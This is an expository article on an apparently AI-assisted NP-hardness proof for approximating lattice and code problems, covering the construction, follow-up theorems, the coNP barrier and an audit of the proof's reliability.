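This example uses arithmetic modulo 5, which is easier to follow than the field OpenAI uses, where $1+1=0$. Let $x_1$ be true, with anchor 0, and let $x_2$ be false, with anchor 1. The polynomial is then $f(X) = 1 - X$. Its values at the remaining points 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 3 and 2. The construction records these values in a table with one row per point and one column per possible value.

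| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The equations test power sums, because requiring the table to come from a polynomial is not a linear condition. For each row and each exponent $j$ up to some limit $T$, the test adds up the $j$th powers of the columns that contain a 1. If the table comes from a polynomial $f$, this sum is $f(X)^j$, so the sums for a given $j$ must be the values of some polynomial of degree at most $dj$, where $d$ is the number of variables. This condition is linear in the table's entries because the power of each column is a fixed number.

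The toy table is too small for this test to work. With $d = 2$ and $j = 1$, the test allows degree 2, and any three values fit a polynomial of degree at most 2. The real construction therefore needs more than $dT$ rows.

Each clause also has a table for every way of satisfying it, and these tables must add up to the main table. In an honest solution, one of them is a copy of the main table and the others are empty.

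A further test checks that each of these tables matches its label. If $f(0) = 1$, then $f(X) - 1$ is divisible by $X$, and the quotient is a polynomial of lower degree. In the example, the quotient is 4 at all three points. If the same table were labelled "$x_1$ false", the test would use $f(X)/X$, whose values are 2, 1 and 3. These do not lie on a straight line, so the table would fail.

Finally, every row of the main table must contain an odd number of ones. Without this condition, empty tables would pass every test, so every formula would give a yes-instance. The degenerate vector with $z_0 = 0$ caused the same problem earlier.

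For the forward direction, a satisfying assignment puts a single 1 in each row of the main table and of each clause's table. With $\ell$ clauses and $|P|$ rows per table, this solution has $R = (\ell+1)|P|$ ones.

### Getting an assignment back

The proof of the converse starts from any solution with at most about $M^{1/200}R$ ones, where $M$ is the total number of entries in the tables. Such a solution need not come from a polynomial, and a row may contain several ones. The proof recovers a satisfying assignment in four steps.

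1. Because there are few ones overall, most rows have few ones. The proof sets the crowded rows aside.
2. In the other rows, the power sums determine which columns contain ones. For example, if two columns add up to 0 modulo 5 and their squares add up to 3, they are the roots of $Z^2 + 1$, which are 2 and 3. Since the sums in different rows are values of common polynomials, the proof can do this for all rows together. It obtains, for each table, one polynomial in $Z$ whose coefficients depend on the point $X$.
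3. The quotient tests force every root from a table labelled "$x_i$ true" to have the value 1 at the anchor of $x_i$. Roots from a table labelled "$x_i$ false" have the value 0 there.
4. The odd-row condition ensures that the main table has a root. Because the tables for each clause add up to the main table, this root also occurs in at least one table for every clause, and that table's label gives a way to satisfy the clause. Two labels cannot disagree about a shared variable, because the root has only one value at its anchor.

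The third step needs care because a root need not be a polynomial in $X$. It could be a square root of $X$, for instance, so the proof must define what it means to evaluate a root at an anchor. OpenAI uses valuations, which measure how strongly a function vanishes or blows up at a point. Hair and Sahai work with the coefficients of the whole polynomial instead of evaluating individual roots.

The last stage turns codewords into lattice points by working modulo 2. The number of differing positions becomes a squared distance, so taking the square root halves the exponent from $1/200$ to $1/400$.

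### Three cases for a short vector

Hair and Sahai adapted these tables to the shortest vector problem, where a vector's length is the $p$th root of the sum of its entries' $p$th powers, for $p > 2$. This problem has no target to force rows to be nonempty. Their tables also contain numbers modulo a large prime $q$ instead of ones and zeros, so entries can cancel in the power sums. The lattice consists of all integer tables that pass the tests modulo $q$, after a matrix of plus and minus ones spreads each row over $L$ coordinates. A satisfying assignment gives a vector of length $r_0 = (RL)^{1/p}$.

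For an unsatisfiable formula, every nonzero vector must be much longer than $r_0$. The table gives the three bounds for $p = 4$ and the smallest parameters the proof allows. $S$, which is at least 102, measures the size of the formula, and $S_0$ is a threshold somewhat larger than $R$.

| Entries of the table, before spreading | Why the vector is long | Length divided by $r_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| All are multiples of $q$ | Some entry is at least $q$ in size | At least $S^8$ |
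| More than $S_0$ are not multiples of $q$ | There are many nonzero entries | More than $S^{22/23}$ |
| At least one, but at most $S_0$, are not multiples of $q$ | Some row has more than $4S^9$ nonzero entries | More than $S^{3/2}$ |

Suppose the proof omitted the case of vectors whose entries are all multiples of the modulus $q$. The lattice always contains a table with $q in one place and zeros elsewhere. If $q$ were 2, as in OpenAI's construction, this vector would have length $2L^{1/4}$, which is less than $r_0$ once $R$ exceeds 16. Every formula would then give a yes-instance, but a proof without this case would read equally well for either modulus.

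If the proof omitted the case with more than $S_0$ entries, the argument for crowded rows would not fill the gap. That argument recovers polynomials from rows with few entries, and a heavy table may not have enough such rows.

Only the case with at most $S_0$ entries uses the assumption that the formula is unsatisfiable. The other two bounds hold for every formula. A proof that omitted this case would therefore apply to satisfiable formulas too, even though their lattices contain a vector of length $r_0$. A reader who notes where the proof uses each hypothesis would find this omission.

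The same case also explains the restriction to $p > 2$. For Euclidean length ($p = 2$), the other two bounds still work, but the bound for light tables falls below $r_0$ and proves nothing. A proof that covered $p = 2$ by saying "the Euclidean case is similar" would therefore lack a valid argument for light tables.

### The Lean certificate and running time

People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki examined the repository as it stood on 2 August. Its metadata list no `sorry` placeholders in the principal result of any chapter, although some challenge files include them on purpose.

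They do not quote the formal statement for chapter 7 or report whether it bounds the running time. If it doesn't, the certificate covers at most the two directions, and a reader has to check the running time separately. A statement without that bound would also need to name OpenAI's map. Otherwise, a map that looks up each answer would satisfy it.

The running time is easy to bound by hand. Let $N$ be the sum of 100, the formula's length, its number of variables and its number of clauses. According to Song's summary, the field has about $N^{200}$ elements and the tables have at most a constant times $N^{401}$ entries. A program can find the field by trying every candidate for its defining polynomial, write out the linear tests, and process them by Gaussian elimination. Each step takes time polynomial in $N$. But $N$ is always more than 100, so the tables have roughly $10^{800}$ entries even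 for the shortest formula.

Hair and Sahai cite chapter 7 as updated on 6 August, four days after the Lean snapshot in the audit. Anyone relying on the certificate for a printed estimate should check that the estimate did not change between those dates.

### Two compressed calculations written out

Two of the assessments that Sienicki and Sienicki collected concern chapter 7. According to them, the recovery of the polynomials, the valuation argument and the calculation of the exponent are coherent, and the theorem is highly likely to be correct, but some threshold and degree calculations are dense or abbreviated. An abbreviated calculation is an expository omission only if a reader can fill in the missing steps, so it is worth trying to do so.

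Take the claim that few rows are crowded. OpenAI calls a row crowded if it has more than $N^4$ ones. A solution with at most $M^{1/200}R$ ones can have at most $M^{1/200}R/N^4$ crowded rows in any table. Since $M$ is at most about $N^{401}$, the factor $M^{1/200}$ is about $N^{2.005}$. The honest weight $R$ is at most $N|P|$. The number of crowded rows is therefore at most about

$$\frac{N^{2.005}\cdot N\,|P|}{N^4} = \frac{|P|}{N^{0.995}},$$

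or around 1 percent of the rows, up to a constant factor.

The degree calculation has an even larger margin. Recovering the polynomials requires more than $2d\kappa^2T$ usable rows, where $\kappa = N^4$ is the limit for a crowded row and $T = N^{30}$ is the highest power tested. Since $d$ is at most $N$, that threshold is at most $2N^{39}$, while the table has about $N^{200}$ rows. Both steps work as expected, so the compression is harmless at these points.

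This slack also shows that the exponent $1/400$ has no special meaning. Peikert asked a model to improve it and got about $1/28$ by changing only the parameters. He calls the proof original and elegant, and neither he nor the colleagues he asked had seen the technique before. His comments show that an expert followed the idea, but he does not describe a line-by-line check.

### Stronger theorems and reuse

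Sources quote different exponents for Song's result because a revision raised them. The version submitted to Preprints.org on 11 August proves hardness within $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$ for closest vector and $n^{1/4-\epsilon}$ for nearest codeword, for every fixed $\epsilon > 0$. The current version, *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026), revised on 26 August, raises these factors to $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and $n^{1-\epsilon}$.

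The audit by Sienicki and Sienicki, dated 10 September, still gives the older exponents. Gao cites a manuscript by Song that has the newer exponents but is dated 7 August. The exponents in the title therefore identify a version more reliably than the date does.

| Work | Factor proved hard | Relation to OpenAI's proof | AI use disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $n^{1/400}$, closest vector | The original | A model found the arguments, helped prepare the manuscripts and wrote the Lean proofs |
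| Song, first version | $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$, closest vector | Keeps the tables and tests, with new estimates in the converse | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Song, current version | $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$, closest vector | Starts from quadratic equations instead | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Hair and Sahai | $n^{\epsilon}$ for small $\epsilon$, shortest vector with $p > 2$ | Generalises the tables and tests | AI used for everything listed except asking the research question |
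| Gao | Same exponents as Song's current version | Explains and refines Song's proof | GPT-6 Astra assisted with research and writing |

Song's theorem implies OpenAI's because it proves hardness for a larger approximation factor. Any algorithm that approximates within OpenAI's factor of $n^{1/400}$ also approximates within Song's, so if Song's factor is hard, OpenAI's is too. The two theorems are comparable because both use Euclidean distance, take $n$ to be the rank and rely on deterministic reductions. By contrast, a follow-up to chapter 4 confirms that the conjecture is false but does not imply OpenAI's theorem, because it constructs only one pair of groups and OpenAI claims an infinite family.

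A stronger theorem supports the conclusion of chapter 7 but doesn't show that the chapter's proof is correct. The support is weaker when the two proofs share parts. Song's first version keeps OpenAI's equations, forward direction, and the step that matches roots with clauses, so a mistake in any of these would affect both proofs. It replaces the two estimates in the converse that weakened the result most. The current version changes more, because it encodes a formula as quadratic equations before building the code.

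Gao re-derives that later proof for graduate students, with the background in appendices. For a nearest codeword factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$, Gao lowers the upper bound on the code length from a power of about $8/\epsilon^2$ in the number of variables of the quadratic system to a power of about $4/\epsilon^2$. Gao also finds that the converse does not need the quadratic equations to have few terms. Making these changes requires working through the steps that used the original parameters and hypothesis, so the re-derivation is better evidence about Song's argument than a summary would be. It bears on OpenAI's argument only through the implication between the theorems.

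Hair and Sahai test OpenAI's own method more directly. OpenAI's recovery lemma covers tables in which every nonzero entry is 1. Hair and Sahai prove a version for arbitrary nonzero entries, where sums can be zero even though the row is not empty, and they do not assume OpenAI's theorem. Martin assumes Song's factor and carries it over to ideal lattices, so that citation adds no evidence for Song's theorem. If Song's proof failed, Martin's algorithm would still work, but the stated factor for the closest vector problem would be unsupported.

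Daqing Wan's results on the Euclidean shortest vector problem should not count as a check on chapter 7, though they are easily mistaken for another follow-up. In March 2026, before OpenAI's announcement, Wan gave a deterministic hardness proof for factors below $\sqrt2$. *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* extended this result in August. Hirahara, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems*, describe the extension as an amplification by tensor products, a way of combining lattices that multiplies the gap. Wan's line of work builds on earlier lattices from Reed–Solomon codes, and neither account of it mentions OpenAI's construction.

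Hirahara and colleagues also report that GPT-6 found a reduction for a related problem about codes. Venkatesan Guruswami and Xuandi Ren mention the reduction in a footnote but left the proof out of their paper because they had not carefully verified it. Hirahara and colleagues then identified the fact about finite fields that made the algebra work, and obtained essentially the same parameters with a short proof of their own.

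### A limit on the exponent

A reviewer can compare a claimed hardness factor with known limits before reading the proof. The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers have short witnesses. In 2005 Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev proved in *Lattice Problems in NP ∩ coNP* that the yes-or-no version of closest vector is in both NP and coNP when the factor is $C\sqrt n$, for some constant $C$. Gao reports that any $C$ above about 0.3676 is enough.

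If this problem were NP-hard at that factor, a reduction would map every unsatisfiable formula to a lattice and a target far from it, and the short witness for that distance would certify that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every problem in NP would then have short witnesses for its no answers, so NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect. Regev's survey *On the Complexity of Lattice Problems with Polynomial Approximation Factors* shows that the same conclusion follows for lattice problems even if the reduction calls a solver for the lattice problem many times.

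The exponents $1/400$, $1/8-\epsilon$ and $1/2-\epsilon$ are all below the limit. The nearest codeword problem has a different limit. A polynomial-time algorithm approximates it within a constant times $n/\log n$, so NP-hardness at that factor would imply P = NP. Song's factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ is below that.

The check works only if $n$ is the rank. OpenAI's factor is $M^{1/400}$, which is about $N^{1.0025}$ in terms of the formula's size $N$. A reviewer who mistook $N$ for the rank would think the theorem had broken the barrier.

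An exponent below the limit is weak evidence that a proof is correct, since a wrong proof can also have one. But the barrier is a theorem, so a conflict with it is a better reason to doubt a result than a conflict with an expert's expectations. Peikert, for example, says that before August he would probably have guessed that even a tiny polynomial factor was not NP-hard.

### The lost overbar

Objections to a proof need checking as well. Chapter 6 of OpenAI's manuscript considers games in which a referee questions two players who share quantum entanglement, and proves that their chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. One lemma selects copies step by step. Let $D$ be the set of copies selected so far, $W_D$ the event that the players win all of those, and $W_i$ the event that they win copy $i$. The lemma uses the condition that $\Pr(\overline{W_i}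 \mid W_D)$, averaged over all copies $i$ outside $D$, exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

The bar over $W_i$ means "not". Under this condition, players who have won every selected copy still lose a remaining one with an average probability above $\delta$. At least one remaining copy therefore has a loss probability above $\delta$, and adding it to $D$ multiplies the chance of winning every selected copy by less than $1-\delta$.

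An early audit of this chapter reported that the condition had the wrong polarity. Automatic text extraction from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to describe the probability of winning. Players who always win satisfy that altered condition, yet their chance of winning everything never falls. The objection was mathematically correct for the altered formula, but OpenAI had not written that formula. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after inspecting the typeset manuscript, and they keep a record of the withdrawal and the reason for it.

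The same error can occur in lattice proofs, because text extraction often flattens exponents and can turn $n^{1/400}$ into "n1/400". Anyone who gives an extracted proof to a model grader should check any disputed formula against the typeset page before accepting the objection.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Sienicki and Sienicki found no surviving confirmed error in a principal result in any of the 18 assessments. They do not claim to have reconstructed the ten proofs, and they warn that the number of documents is not the number of independent reviewers. They organised the project and wrote part of the record they evaluate, including the mistaken objection to chapter 6. They disclose this conflict of interest and their use of generative AI to write and check the article.

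The depth of review varies between chapters. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have one assessment each. The two reviewers of chapter 8, on the volume of convex bodies, found no error. One recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki record the chapter as "verification incomplete" instead of averaging the recommendations.

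Two favourable reports of limited depth are weaker evidence for chapter 7 than a stronger theorem and a generalised proof of the main lemma. The reports are more useful as a guide to what still needs checking. They are public, so a reader can see which threshold calculations each reviewer worked through and check the others first.
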